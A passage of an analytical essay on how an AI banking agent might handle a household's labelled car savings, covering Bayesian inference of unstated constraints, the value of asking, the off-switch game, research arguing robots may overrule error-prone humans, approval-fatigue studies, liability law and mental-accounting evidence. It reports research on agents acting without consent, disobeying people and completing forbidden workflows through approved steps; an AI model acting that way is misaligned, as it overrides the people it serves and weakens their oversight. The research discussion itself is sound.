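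A more careful agent would directly compare the two explanations, purpose and neglect, and keep a probability for each. Papadimitriou, Brown and Anwar take this approach with robots in *Bayesian Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, inferring a probability distribution over constraints and allowing for people who act imperfectly. The household's case is simple enough to calculate by hand.

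Either the household is reserving the $5,000 for a car, or it bought the car long ago and has neglected the account since. Before looking at the transactions, the agent considers these equally likely. It then finds that the household took nothing out for 14 months, and that during this time it paid an overdraft fee on its checking account without drawing on the savings. The probabilities here are assumptions:

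| What the agent sees | Chance if reserved | Chance if neglected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings untouched for 14 months | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Overdraft fee paid without using the savings | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.67 |

Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by each ratio:

$$\frac{1}{1} \times \frac{0.9}{0.6} \times \frac{0.5}{0.3} = \frac{5}{2}$$

The odds are now 5 to 2 that the money is reserved, a probability of about 71%. To avoid counting the same inaction twice, the agent must fill the overdraft row with the chances of seeing that fee when it already knows the savings were untouched.

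Odds of 5 to 2 would change what the agent should do. If every reserved fund were needed within the year, repaying the card would be the better choice only if being without the money cost less than about $300, down from $756 at even odds. If only half were needed that soon, the limit would be about $1,360.

But the result depends heavily on the assumed 0.6, which means that a household with no plans for the money would have had a 40% chance of dipping into it over 14 months. If this household is as inert as many of those in the mortgage studies, the chance that neglected savings would sit untouched might be 0.95. The ratio is then 0.9 to 0.95, which makes the 14 months very slightly better evidence of neglect than of the money being reserved. The overdraft may also be worthless as evidence. If the bank charged the fee automatically and the household noticed a week later, it never chose the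 fee over the savings, and that ratio drops to 1. With both changes, the probability that the money is reserved falls from 71% to 49%, close to where the agent started.

Defenders of the view can reply that deliberate acts are stronger evidence than inaction, and the arithmetic supports them. If neglected savings would sit untouched for a given period with a chance of 0.95, then seeing them untouched for that long can multiply the odds that the money is reserved by no more than about 1.05, because the chance of inaction if it is reserved can't exceed 1. A deliberate act has no such limit, because a household that has neglected an account will very rarely do anything to it on purpose.

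Suppose the household received a warning before the overdraft, opened its banking app, looked at both balances and let the fee happen anyway. A household with no use for the savings would almost certainly have moved some across. If the chance that such a household would pay the fee is 0.1 instead of 0.3, the odds that the savings are reserved rise from 5:2 to 15:2. Or suppose the household raised its automatic monthly transfer into the savings account from $100 to $150 last spring. The transfer itself could continue through inertia, but somebody had to decide to raise it. If 30% of households with a reserved fund would do this and 2% of those with a neglected one would, the increase alone multiplies the odds by 15.

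Lindner and Shah explain the intuition with a house of cards. A visitor who finds one in a room avoids knocking it over, because somebody obviously put effort into building it. Opening a separate account and naming it "car" also takes some effort, though less. But that effort shows only that the money had a purpose when the household named the account, so a small act last month may be better evidence of what the household wants now than a large one two years ago. The AI agent in Song, Li and colleagues' *From Profiling to Synthesis* (2026) uses a similar ranking, giving explicit feedback more weight than patterns in behaviour.

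This reply supports the view only for accounts where people have done something deliberate. Many accounts will show only wages coming in, bills going out and a balance that nobody touches, and for these the agent will stay close to the odds it started with. Shah and colleagues suggest that when an instruction conflicts with what a robot has inferred, the robot could tell Alice about the conflict and ask her. Asking the household whether it still plans to buy a car would probably reveal more than watching the account for another 14 months.

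## The case for asking first and leaving the decision to the person

The household knows whether it is still saving for a car, so an agent that doesn't know could ask. On this view, the agent should ask before it moves the money, even if it has a good guess.

The agent could ask about the savings and act on the answer, or it could propose a particular transfer and make it only with approval. The choice matters when the agent asks the wrong question. Suppose the $5,000 in the "car" account now belongs to a household member's mother. If the agent asks whether the household still plans to buy a car, the truthful answer is no, and the agent pays off the card with the mother's money. If it instead proposes paying $4,200 from the "car" account to the card, the household can object for a reason the agent never considered. But the household must decide on every proposal, whereas one answer, such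 as "never touch that account", can govern transfers for years.

### What a question is worth

At the earlier odds of 5 to 2, there is a 5/7 chance that the savings are reserved and a 2/7 chance that they aren't. Repaying the card costs the household *L* if they are reserved and gains it $756 over a year if they aren't. The agent has three options:

| What the agent does | Average result over a year |
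|---|---|
| Repays the card without asking | $216 − 5*L*/7 |
| Leaves the savings alone | $0 |
| Asks, and repays only if the money isn't reserved | $216, less the cost of asking |

The $216 is 2/7 of $756. Repaying the card without asking loses money on average if *L* is more than about $302. If the household answers truthfully, asking avoids that loss and keeps the whole gain.

The value of the question is the difference between asking and the better of the other two options:

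$$\min\left(216,\ \tfrac{5}{7}L\right)$$

If the cost to the household of touching reserved money, *L*, is only $100, an agent that can't ask should repay the card, for an average gain of about $145. Asking first raises the average gain to $216, so the question is worth $71. If *L* is above $302, an agent that can't ask should leave the savings alone, and the question is worth the full $216.

Against this, the household spends perhaps a minute answering, and the card charges interest while the agent waits. If the money turns out not to be reserved, the delay costs $2.07 a day, or about $14.50 a week. At these odds, a week's delay costs $4 on average, so asking is clearly worth it here.

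An agent should ask first only if the time the question takes is worth less to the person than both the average gain the agent would give up by doing nothing and the average loss it would risk by acting. Moving $1,000 from checking into savings for ten days earns about $1.10, and a minute of someone's attention is probably worth more than that. If there is any real chance that the transfer would leave a bill short, the agent should leave the money where it is without asking. If there is a 1% chance that a transfer would do $50 of harm, a question saves 50 cents on average, so the agent may as well act.

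The calculation therefore doesn't support asking about every transfer. People who want approval for every transfer can reply that the agent's probabilities may be badly wrong, since estimates such as the 5-to-2 odds rest on assumed figures. An agent that moves money only after the person truthfully says yes never touches reserved money, whatever its estimate was.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reaches the same result with a well-known model from AI safety research. A robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or tell a person what it intends to do and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it proceed or switches it off. The action is worth *U* to the person, and switching off is worth zero. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it doesn't know *U*.

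Suppose the person lets the action go ahead whenever it would help them and stops it whenever it would hurt. The robot's incentive to wait, compared with its next best option, is then

$$\Delta = \min\{\,E[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\ \ E[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\,\}$$

For the household, *U* is $756 with probability 2/7 and −*L* with probability 5/7, so Δ is the value of the question above. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both a gain and a loss. The robot therefore leaves its off switch alone without a separate rule against disabling it, because the person's decision gives it information about *U*.

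This depends on the robot being uncertain. If it is sure that the action is good, it gains nothing by waiting, and any chance that the person will refuse by mistake makes it better to act immediately. An agent that assumes there are no unstated limits is sure that repaying the card is worth $756, so it has no reason to wait for the household's opinion.

The result also depends on the person being reasonably rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool, which would be irresponsible to offer the toddler a big red off switch. They then consider a person who makes mistakes, but mostly when little is at stake. This person lets an action proceed with probability

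$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-U/k}}$$

where a larger *k* means more random decisions. If *k* is $500 and touching the car fund would cost the household $1,000, the household would wrongly approve the transfer 12% of the time, and would approve it 82% of the time if the money were not reserved. Waiting for approval is then worth about $92 on average, down from $216. If touching the fund would cost $5,000, the household would almost never approve it by mistake, and waiting would be worth $177.

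When the robot's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to wait becomes

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\, P(\text{correction})$$

π′ measures how sharply the person's chance of approving rises with *U*, and a correction is a decision that goes against the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if those corrections were random. The robot does better to wait when it is very unsure and the person's decisions closely follow their own interests. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

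Making an agent as unsure as possible doesn't solve the problem. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot did the most good when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. A bank agent that was equally unsure about everything would send the household proposals for $1.10 transfers and couldn't tell which proposals mattered.

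### When the agent might know better

Several of the same researchers also argued against obedience. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), a person gives a robot a series of orders and sometimes chooses badly. The robot uses the orders to estimate what the person values, then takes the action that is best according to that estimate. If its model of the person is correct, the best robot of this kind never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and it does better whenever the person is prone to mistakes. The more often the person errs, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, although it learns more slowly because the orders are noisier evidence.

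Households make many such financial errors. If an agent that needs approval proposes a cheaper mortgage to one of the Danish borrowers who put off refinancing, and the borrower says "not now", the agent has to let the losses continue.

But the guarantee holds only if the robot's model includes everything the person cares about. Milli and colleagues simulated people who cared about ten features of each action. Robots whose models lacked some of these features disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features to the model did much less damage. Robots with these models obeyed more often than they needed to, but still did better than one that always obeyed.

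An unstated constraint is a feature missing from the agent's model. If the model includes only interest and fees, a household that refuses to use its car fund to repay its card appears to be making a $756 mistake. The refusal makes sense once the model accounts for money that people have set aside. The argument for overruling people is therefore weakest when they are relying on limits they haven't mentioned.

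The paper also gives a way to detect the problem. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether a model fitted to that order alone would have followed it. With the right features and the recommended estimation method, the fitted model should nearly always follow the order. If it often doesn't, the robot's model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. A bank agent could similarly wait for approval at first and count the refusals that its model can't explain.

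### How often to ask

Even if questions took no time or effort, asking too often can make an agent's understanding of a person less accurate. In *Personalized Robo-Advising*, Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou (2019) study a robo-adviser, a program that manages a client's investments and asks from time to time how much risk they are willing to take. Between consultations, life events such as a change in income can alter the client's real risk tolerance in ways the adviser can't observe. The client's answers are also biased by how markets have done since the last consultation. Clients overstate their risk tolerance after markets do well and understate it after markets do badly.

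Over a longer interval between questions, good and bad market months tend to cancel out, so the client's answer is less biased, but the adviser spends more time working from old information. The adviser should ask in every period if the client has no bias, and only once, at the start, if the client's circumstances never change. Between these extremes, there is a single best interval, which gets longer as the client's bias or market volatility increases and shorter as personal changes become larger or more frequent.

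They also prove a simple condition under which the adviser shouldn't ask in every period:

$$q\,s < b\,v$$

Here *q* is the chance of a personal change in each period, *s* is its typical size, *b* is how strongly recent returns bias the client, and *v* is the volatility of returns. In their illustrations, *q* is 5% a month and *s* is 0.64, so the left-hand side is 0.03. With *b* at 4 and annual volatility of 20%, the right-hand side is 0.23 a month. Their approximate formula gives a best interval of about four months for such a client.

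Some firms have similar rules. Wealthfront, an American robo-adviser, let clients change their risk score only once a month. It encouraged clients who tried to change it more than three times in a year to find another investment manager.

The four-month interval doesn't apply to household cash, because nobody has measured the equivalent biases. A household might feel rich on payday and poor after a heating bill, and answer a question about spare money differently each time. The purpose of a car fund probably changes less often, but it can change completely in a day. The model's general form allows events to trigger a consultation, which would suit an agent better than a fixed schedule. For example, a large payment to a car dealer would be a good reason to ask what the car fund is for now.

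### Advisers' duties, mandates and staged transfers

Human advisers already have to ask about a customer's finances. Under the US Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest, a broker who recommends an investment to an ordinary customer must make a reasonable effort to learn about that customer, including their liquidity needs and how long they can leave the money invested. An older suitability rule from FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, lists the same facts. Because the duty to ask falls on the broker, a customer who forgets to mention next month's house purchase has some protection. Capponi and colleagues note that American robo-advisers are fiduciaries, which means they must act in the client's best interest.

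These rules cover advice about securities, so they probably don't apply to an agent that only pays a card bill or moves cash between deposit accounts. The household could still suffer the same harm if the agent didn't ask about the household's liquidity needs.

Developers of payment systems rely more on permission given in advance. A spending mandate allows an agent to pay within limits, such as a maximum amount, a list of payees or an expiry date. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the protocols that agents use to pay. Some include spending limits, ways to revoke an agent's authority, or escrow, which holds a payment until the other side delivers. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) describes the payment a user wants in machine-readable form, so that agents can negotiate before committing to it. Most of these protocols were still proposals or had few users in early 2026.

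A mandate protects the household from an agent that spends too much or pays a stranger, but it does much less to keep the agent within unstated constraints. A mandate to pay the card company up to $4,200 would permit the payment from the car fund, because the amount and payee are correct and the mandate doesn't include the purpose of the savings.

Mao and colleagues distinguish four levels of autonomy for agents that handle money. An advisory agent only makes recommendations. A supervised agent carries out, within strict limits, the types of transaction people have approved in advance, and leaves exceptions to them. A delegated agent acts within a policy that people review from time to time, and a fully autonomous agent has only goals and constraints. An agent that asks and then acts could work at any level above advisory, but one that must always wait for approval couldn't work above the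 supervised level.

An agent can also reduce the harm from a wrong guess by moving money in stages. Suppose it repays the card in six monthly payments of $700, starting now, and tells the household about each one. If the household objects after the first, the car fund is short by $700 instead of $4,200. If the money was never reserved for the car, the delay costs $157.50 in extra interest. At odds of 5 to 2 that it was reserved, the average cost is $45, which is reasonable if the household reads its messages.

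The household may not reply, so the agent needs a policy for silence. In the Chicago refinancing trial, 84% of borrowers didn't respond to an offer of a lower rate. If the household was equally likely to ignore the agent, and the agent did nothing without approval, asking would be worth about $35 instead of $216. If the agent treated silence as consent, it would usually be acting without an answer, which at these odds loses money once *L* is above $302. Silence could reasonably count as consent for a transfer the household can undo the next day, such as one between two savings accounts at the same bank. Repaying a card is harder to undo, because the card company may not lend the money back.

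### Whether people check what they approve

The main objection to this view is that people approve things without checking them. Recent experiments support the objection, though none involved people's own money.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers each to approve or deny 12 requests from an AI agent. Half the requests broke a restriction the user had set, though many of these looked harmless on their own. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asked to send the auditor a file it had built earlier from the raw invoices.

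Volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests when shown a conventional prompt, which briefly described the next action. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's restriction and a full log of earlier steps reduced it to 32.5%. Approval was 24.2% with a fourth version, which contained the same facts as the log but also stated the combined consequence of the steps. This last improvement is uncertain, with an adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points and a 95% interval that includes zero. Most of the benefit came from giving people the relevant facts. Volunteers took a median of 33 seconds to decide with the fourth version, compared with 16 for the conventional prompt, and they also approved slightly fewer of the legitimate requests.

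A bank agent could cause the same problem in two steps. On Monday it moves $4,200 from the "car" account to checking, and on Tuesday it asks to pay the card from checking. The household sees a request to pay its own card from its everyday account and has no obvious reason to refuse.

These error rates change the value of proposing a transfer. Suppose the household behaved like the volunteers with the conventional prompt, approving 55% of transfers that touch reserved money and 91.7% of those that don't. Proposing the card repayment would then be worth, on average,

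$$\tfrac{2}{7}(0.917)(756) - \tfrac{5}{7}(0.55)L \approx 198 - 0.39L$$

This is negative once *L* is above about $504, so the household would then be better off if the agent never suggested the transfer. With the version that stated the consequence, the limit rises to about $1,070. The person in the off-switch game gets more careful as the stakes rise, but someone who approves by reflex doesn't, so the proposal becomes more dangerous as the possible loss grows.

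The household would probably do better than the volunteers, who were reviewing a restriction in an invented scenario. People know what their own savings are for. They can use that knowledge only if the prompt shows which account the money comes from and how much will be left in it.

Letting people write rules in advance doesn't obviously help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action separately let through 40.3% of the unrequested actions. Those who first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, let through about 60%. A model that reviewed actions automatically let through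 about 46%.

The rules failed mainly because people rarely used them to make decisions in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions during the day. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133. Asking a household to set limits in advance may therefore produce a list of accounts marked "ask me" and approvals no more careful than before.

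An agent also shouldn't treat approvals as good evidence of what people want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, finds that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and deadline pressure instead of preference. A household that approves ten small transfers out of its car fund may still care about the fund. The study also suggests that prompts should show whether the user can undo an action, which would help people focus on the transfers they can't reverse.

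Some users stop reading prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do.

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), measurements by the AI company Anthropic suggest that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Supervising this way could work for a programmer who watches an agent edit files and can restore an earlier version, but it would work less well for a household that learns of a transfer after its rent payment has failed.

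The evidence counts fairly strongly against an agent that asks about everything, but much less against one that asks a few questions about large transfers. Weighing what each question is worth already favours asking only those few. Fatigue strengthens the case, because every trivial prompt makes people less likely to read the one about the car fund.

### Who bears the loss

In the United States, Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, generally limits a consumer's loss from unauthorised electronic transfers to $50 if they promptly report a stolen card or password. But a transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the means of access to the person who made it, even if that person went beyond the consumer's instructions. This exception ends once the consumer tells the bank that the person no longer has authority. Beliūnas (2026) writes in *Banks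 are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* that, under the regulation, sharing a password shifts liability to the customer.

The official commentary on the rule uses a family member and a co-worker as examples, so it isn't certain how the rule applies to software. Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, describes the legal protections as murky. The household faces another obstacle because the definition of an unauthorised transfer covers only transfers from which the consumer receives no benefit. The $4,200 card repayment paid off the household's own debt, which is a benefit even though the household can no longer buy the car.

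Banks have been trying to settle in their contracts who is responsible for an AI agent's instructions. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* says that from 24 November 2026 the bank may treat requests from an outside AI tool as the customer's own. Under the full agreement, customers use such agents at their own risk and the bank will not verify the instructions further, according to Faisal (2026), in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*. Other large banks have given similar warnings, which also cover hacked agents (Collins (2026), in *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*). Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, points out that the banks tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants.

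A contract can't waive consumers' rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, so these terms wouldn't protect a bank if a court decided that an agent's transfer was unauthorised under the Act. They would matter more where the customer had clearly authorised the agent but it had misjudged what they wanted, which is the usual situation with an unstated constraint.

*LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) finds no global consensus on who is to blame for an agent's poor decision, even when the user approved the recommendation. Someone who tapped "approve" will struggle to argue that they didn't authorise the transfer, even if the prompt never mentioned that the money came from the car fund. A company could therefore add approval prompts that protect it from complaints more than they protect its customers' savings.

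## Whether labelled savings are a mistake to correct or a rule to keep

The name "car" is a clue to whether the household will need the money, but it may also hold down the household's spending. If it does, an agent could correctly infer that nobody plans to buy a car, repay the card for the $756 gain, and still leave the household poorer a year later because the household ran the card up again. If the label doesn't affect spending, keeping the labelled savings costs the household $756 a year and brings no benefit.

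### Why people divide money they could pool

Richard Thaler, an economist at the University of Chicago, developed the theory of mental accounting. Thaler (1985) started from prospect theory, in which people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point and feel losses more strongly. He added the pleasure of getting a bargain, and then the way households budget. In standard theory, a household spends until an extra dollar is worth the same in every category:

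$$\frac{u_i'(x_i)}{p_i} = \lambda \quad \text{for every category } i$$

Here *x* is the amount bought, *p* its price, *u′* the benefit of a little more, and λ the value of an extra dollar. A household with a separate budget for each category has a separate λ for each. If its holiday budget has money to spare and its repair budget is empty, it could gain by moving $100 to repairs, but it leaves the money where it is. In his 1999 review of the theory, Thaler applied the same idea to the accounts where people keep their wealth.

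Households may put up with this waste because the categories save them effort. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017), explaining Thaler's Nobel prize, said that mental accounts simplify decisions but can also lead people to decide badly. Households may also use the categories for self-control. This second explanation matters more for an agent, because it can do the household's arithmetic but can't easily supply the restraint.

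Thaler recounts in the Chicago Booth Review that his dinner guests once thanked him for moving a bowl of cashews to the kitchen. Standard theory can't explain their thanks, since they could have just stopped eating. With Hersh Shefrin, Thaler modelled a person as a planner who cares about the whole of life and a doer who cares only about the present. The planner can restrain the doer through willpower, which is unpleasant, or through rules that keep temptation out of reach. Naming a savings account "car" works like moving the bowl, because it helps keep the money out of the doer's reach.

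Shefrin and Thaler (1988), in *The Behavioral Life-Cycle Hypothesis*, divided a household's wealth into current income *I*, current assets *A* and future income *F*, and assumed that the temptation to spend falls in that order. So an extra dollar raises spending *C* by different amounts:

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial I} > \frac{\partial C}{\partial A} > \frac{\partial C}{\partial F}$$

The ordinary life-cycle model treats dollars of the same present value alike, whichever of the three accounts they are in. If Shefrin and Thaler are right, an agent that moves money from savings to checking makes it more tempting to spend. Repaying the card is harder to classify, because it turns savings into unused credit, which isn't one of the three accounts.

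George Ainslie, a psychiatrist, compares mental accounts to personal rules. People who see today's choice as a test case for similar choices later have more reason to resist temptation. On this view, a household that takes $200 from its car fund for a weekend away loses more than $200, because it now expects to do the same next time. A transfer the household approved might well count as breaking the rule, but one that an agent made by itself might not, since the household didn't choose it.

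### Money that marks a relationship

The Princeton sociologist Viviana Zelizer thinks psychology explains only part of this. In *A Dollar Is a Dollar Is Not a Dollar* (2017), she argues that people also separate money to mark their relationships with one another. They tip a waiter but not a spouse, and the wrong kind of payment offends people. One family used the compensation they received after a firefighter's death in the September 11 attacks to set up a scholarship fund in his name.

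Suppose $1,000 of the car fund came from a grandparent who wanted the household to have a safer car. If the agent spends it on last year's restaurant bills, the household will have broken an understanding with the grandparent and will eventually have to explain itself, even if it gets a better interest rate or has stronger willpower.

Morduch (2015), in *Economics and the Social Meaning of Money*, gives examples from a project that tracked the finances of 235 American households for a year. Dolores and Antonio, a couple in California, use Antonio's regular pay for bills and set aside his earnings from fixing motorcycles to spend on fun. Susan, a shopkeeper in Mississippi, once served a prison sentence. While she was there, her husband gave her $50 at a time for supplies, and she shared it with prisoners who had nobody to send them money. He objected because he saw the $50 as a gift to her,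 but giving some away made it feel to her like her own share of the family's earnings. Two people in one household can label the same money differently, so an agent that asks only one of them will not learn how the other sees it.

Morduch also sets out the economist's reply. Dolores and Antonio might spend about the same on fun if they pooled everything, because they probably chose the amount of motorcycle money with a rough idea of how much fun they wanted. If so, an agent could merge their accounts without changing what they do. The best evidence on whether that is true comes from spending on petrol, food and heating.

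### Whether labels change what people buy

When the price of every grade of petrol rises by the same amount, drivers lose money just as if their income had fallen, so a household that treats money as fungible should respond to both in the same way. Hastings and Shapiro (2013), in *Fungibility and Consumer Choice*, tested this on 10.5 million purchases by 61,494 American households between 2006 and 2009. A $1 rise in the price per gallon costs a typical household about $1,200 a year. Losing that much income would raise the chance of buying regular petrol by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, judging by how richer and poorer households choose. The price rise actually raised it by 1.4 points. In their main model, households responded 15 times as strongly to higher petrol prices as to an equal loss of income.

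Late 2008 was a useful test because incomes and confidence were collapsing while petrol was getting cheaper. Households moved up to more expensive grades of petrol. Petrol prices didn't affect which brands of milk and orange juice the same households bought, so their effect seems to have stayed within the petrol budget. The Chicago Booth Review notes that for fungibility to explain the behaviour, the 2008 price spike would have had to cut household incomes by almost $100,000.

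The stakes are small at the pump but larger in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the American food benefit. Recipients can spend it only on groceries, but most already spend more than the benefit on food, so for them it should work like cash. In *How Are SNAP Benefits Spent?*, Hastings and Shapiro (2018) followed nearly half a million regular customers of a grocery chain for almost seven years. They measured how spending changed when households joined the programme, when households left it at the end of a fixed eligibility period, and when Congress raised the benefit. In all three cases, food spending rose by about 50 to 60 cents for each extra dollar of benefit. It rose by at most 10 cents for each extra dollar of cash.

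Earlier estimates for food stamps were lower and much less precise, and some researchers couldn't distinguish them from the effect of cash. But the newer result has held up in at least one other setting, the emergency benefits paid during the pandemic. Digital Government Hub's *How Were Extra SNAP Benefits Spent?* summarises an analysis of those benefits that again puts the effect at about 50 cents on the dollar.

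Recipients also became less careful with the labelled money. They used fewer coupons and bought fewer store-brand products, but only for items the benefit covered. Hastings and Shapiro fitted a model in which households find it psychologically unpleasant to stray from their usual food budget. In the fitted model, a household would give up 0.84% of a month's consumption to avoid straying by $100, or about $34 for a household that spends $4,000 a month.

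The British winter fuel payment is an even purer test of a label, because it is cash that recipients can spend on anything. For most of the 2000s, the government paid £250 to households with someone aged 60 or over. Beatty, Blow and colleagues (2014), in *Cash by Any Other Name?*, compared households just below the age limit with households just above it, allowing for differences in total spending. They left out single women and couples in which the woman was older, so that the results would not reflect a pension that women could draw from 60. Households spent an average of 47% of the payment on fuel, compared with the 3% they would have spent if they had treated it like other income. The researchers found no jump in fuel spending at 60 in data from before the payment existed. However, part of the effect may be due to the payment arriving in November or December.

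An agent that treated the £250 as spare cash and moved it into savings before anyone noticed what it was for might therefore cut a pensioner's spending on heating by as much as £110. That could harm someone in a cold house, but it could also be an improvement, since the label may lead people to buy heating they don't need. Research described in the Nuffield Foundation's *Changing the name of the Winter Fuel Payment* found that recipients were up to 62% less likely than similar households to invest in renewable energy technology.

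This evidence is strong enough to show that merging accounts has some effect, but it is weaker on whether that effect would be harmful. Governments chose two of these labels, and all three studies measure how people spend, whereas our household created its own label to stop itself from spending.

### What labels cost

Sussman and O'Brien (2016), in *Knowing When to Spend*, studied people facing an emergency expense who could draw on savings or borrow at high interest. Many would do some of each, but how much of the savings they would use depended on what the money was for. People were more likely to borrow, even at high rates, when keeping the savings intact was part of feeling responsible. Sussman and O'Brien warn that people may protect a fund at a cost greater than the fund itself. Our household would have to carry its card balance for about five and a half years before the net interest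 reached the $4,200 it could have repaid.

Batista, in a University of Chicago dissertation, reports that disclosing the cost of holding savings alongside expensive debt had only a limited effect on behaviour. Showing the household the $63 monthly cost may therefore not be enough to change what it does. The finding is consistent with either a persistent mistake or a considered preference.

People also make errors with debts that are hard to defend as self-control. In a 2019 paper, John Gathergood, Neale Mahoney and colleagues studied British cardholders with two cards. To minimise interest, the cardholders should have put nearly everything they paid above the minimum on the card with the higher rate, but they put only about half there. They tended to split their payments in proportion to the balances, so a card with 60% of the debt got roughly 60% of the money. They did no better when more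 money was at stake. It is hard to see what rule this split could serve, so an agent that redirected the extra payments to the higher-rate card would probably help them with little risk.

Other patterns look like mental accounts. In four experiments, participants in *Winning the Battle but Losing the War* consistently paid off small debts first, even though the larger ones had higher interest rates. They reduced their total debt faster when the researchers kept them from paying off small debts in full and drew their attention to the interest each debt had built up. Trudel, Blanchard and Kettle show that labelling a debt as ordinary or exceptional changes how people repay it, even when the interest rate is the same.

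Clearing small debts first may have a benefit that a short experiment can't detect. Using records from a debt settlement company, David Gal and Blakeley McShane reported in 2012 that clients who closed more of their accounts were more likely to get rid of all their debts, whatever the size of the accounts they closed. Closing an account may encourage people to keep going, but because the order of repayment wasn't assigned at random, the clients who closed more accounts may have been the ones who would have succeeded anyway.

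That encouragement often costs little. Suppose a household owes $600 at 15% and $4,200 at 22%, and has $600 to spare. Paying off the small debt first costs it 7% of $600, or $42 a year. If doing so makes the household even slightly less likely to give up on the larger debt, the agent should probably go along with it. If the debts were $4,000 at 8% and $4,200 at 28%, paying the smaller one first would cost up to $800 a year, and the agent should at least object.

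### When labels hold spending down

In the best-known experiment on restricting access to one's own savings, published in 2006, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin worked with a rural bank in the Philippines and 1,777 of its current and former clients. They offered 710 of these people, chosen at random, an account that paid no extra interest and barred withdrawals until they reached a date or savings goal they had chosen. Of the 710, 28% opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among everyone who got the offer, including those who declined, than in the comparison group.

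According to the life-cycle model, nobody should want a locked account that is otherwise worse than an ordinary one. But 202 people accepted one, which is good evidence that some savers know they need restraint. The other 72% turned it down, and an account that is only named "car" has no lock, so an agent shouldn't assume that every labelled account is a lock its owner wants.

Soft barriers can work too. In *Earmarking and Partitioning*, Soman and Cheema (2011) studied 146 labourers on a construction site in rural India, each earning 670 rupees a week and supporting two small children. They had been saving less than 1% of their pay. Every Saturday, a social worker put 40 or 80 rupees of each man's wages into either one sealed envelope or two, which the family could open at any time. Some envelopes had a photograph of the children.

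Over 14 weeks, families with one envelope saved an average of 241 rupees and families with two saved 414, or about 2.6% and 4.4% of their pay. Photographs raised the average from 304 to 350. Telling families to save 80 rupees a week instead of 40 increased savings only when the money was split between two envelopes. With one envelope, families given the higher target saved less. Soman and Cheema argue that once a family had opened the envelope, it found the rest of the money easy to spend, so families with more in the envelope could lose more of their savings.

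The researchers assigned families to conditions by neighbourhood and social group, to stop them comparing envelopes, so some of the gap could reflect existing differences between the families in each condition. Every family also had some kind of earmark and a weekly visitor who checked on it, so the study provides less evidence about the effect of having a label at all than about how to design one.

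### What the household would gain and lose from a merger

One way an agent could merge the household's money is to pool the checking and car accounts at 4%, so that the checking money also earns interest. If checking holds $1,500 on average, the gain is $60 a year. Spending an extra $5 a month would cancel that gain, so removing a label to earn deposit interest is almost never worth it.

Repaying the card gains the household $63 a month, which leaves more room for error. The household also gets some value from any extra spending, so only part of that money is lost. If each extra dollar spent is worth 50 cents to the household, judged by its own longer-term plans, it would have to overspend by $126 a month to cancel the gain.

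Nobody knows how much an American household would overspend. In India, the second envelope was worth about 1.8% of pay, which would be around $77 a month for our household, paid $2,100 twice a month. The circumstances are far too different to rely on that figure, but it suggests that the restraint an agent removes could be worth about as much as the interest it saves.

Using only part of the fund may make the household more likely to spend the rest on non-essentials. *Splurging after reaching your goal* (2023) reports ten studies with 13,948 people, who were more likely to buy non-essentials from an account they had already drawn on than from an untouched one. The proposed explanation is that a lower balance makes people feel the account has already served its purpose. After repaying the card, the household would have $800 left in an account it used to regard as off limits. This is also a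 reason not to repay in six monthly stages, which would leave the fund partly used for half a year.

An agent can avoid some of the loss by refilling the account. Chicago Policy Review's *Spend or Save?*, which discusses Sussman and O'Brien's work, raises the idea of automatically replenishing earmarked savings after an emergency. The same would work after a card repayment. Suppose the household has been paying $200 a month toward the card and puts nothing new on it. If it leaves the car fund alone, it clears the card in 27 months. If the agent uses the fund to repay the card today and then sends the $200 a month to the car account, the fund is back above $5,000 in 21 months. By month 27, the household is about $1,000 better off than if it had left the fund alone.

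That plan is better than leaving the fund alone or simply emptying it, provided the household won't need the car before the fund recovers. It keeps the account, its name and the monthly habit, but it can't guarantee that the household won't spend on the card once it has $4,200 of available credit.

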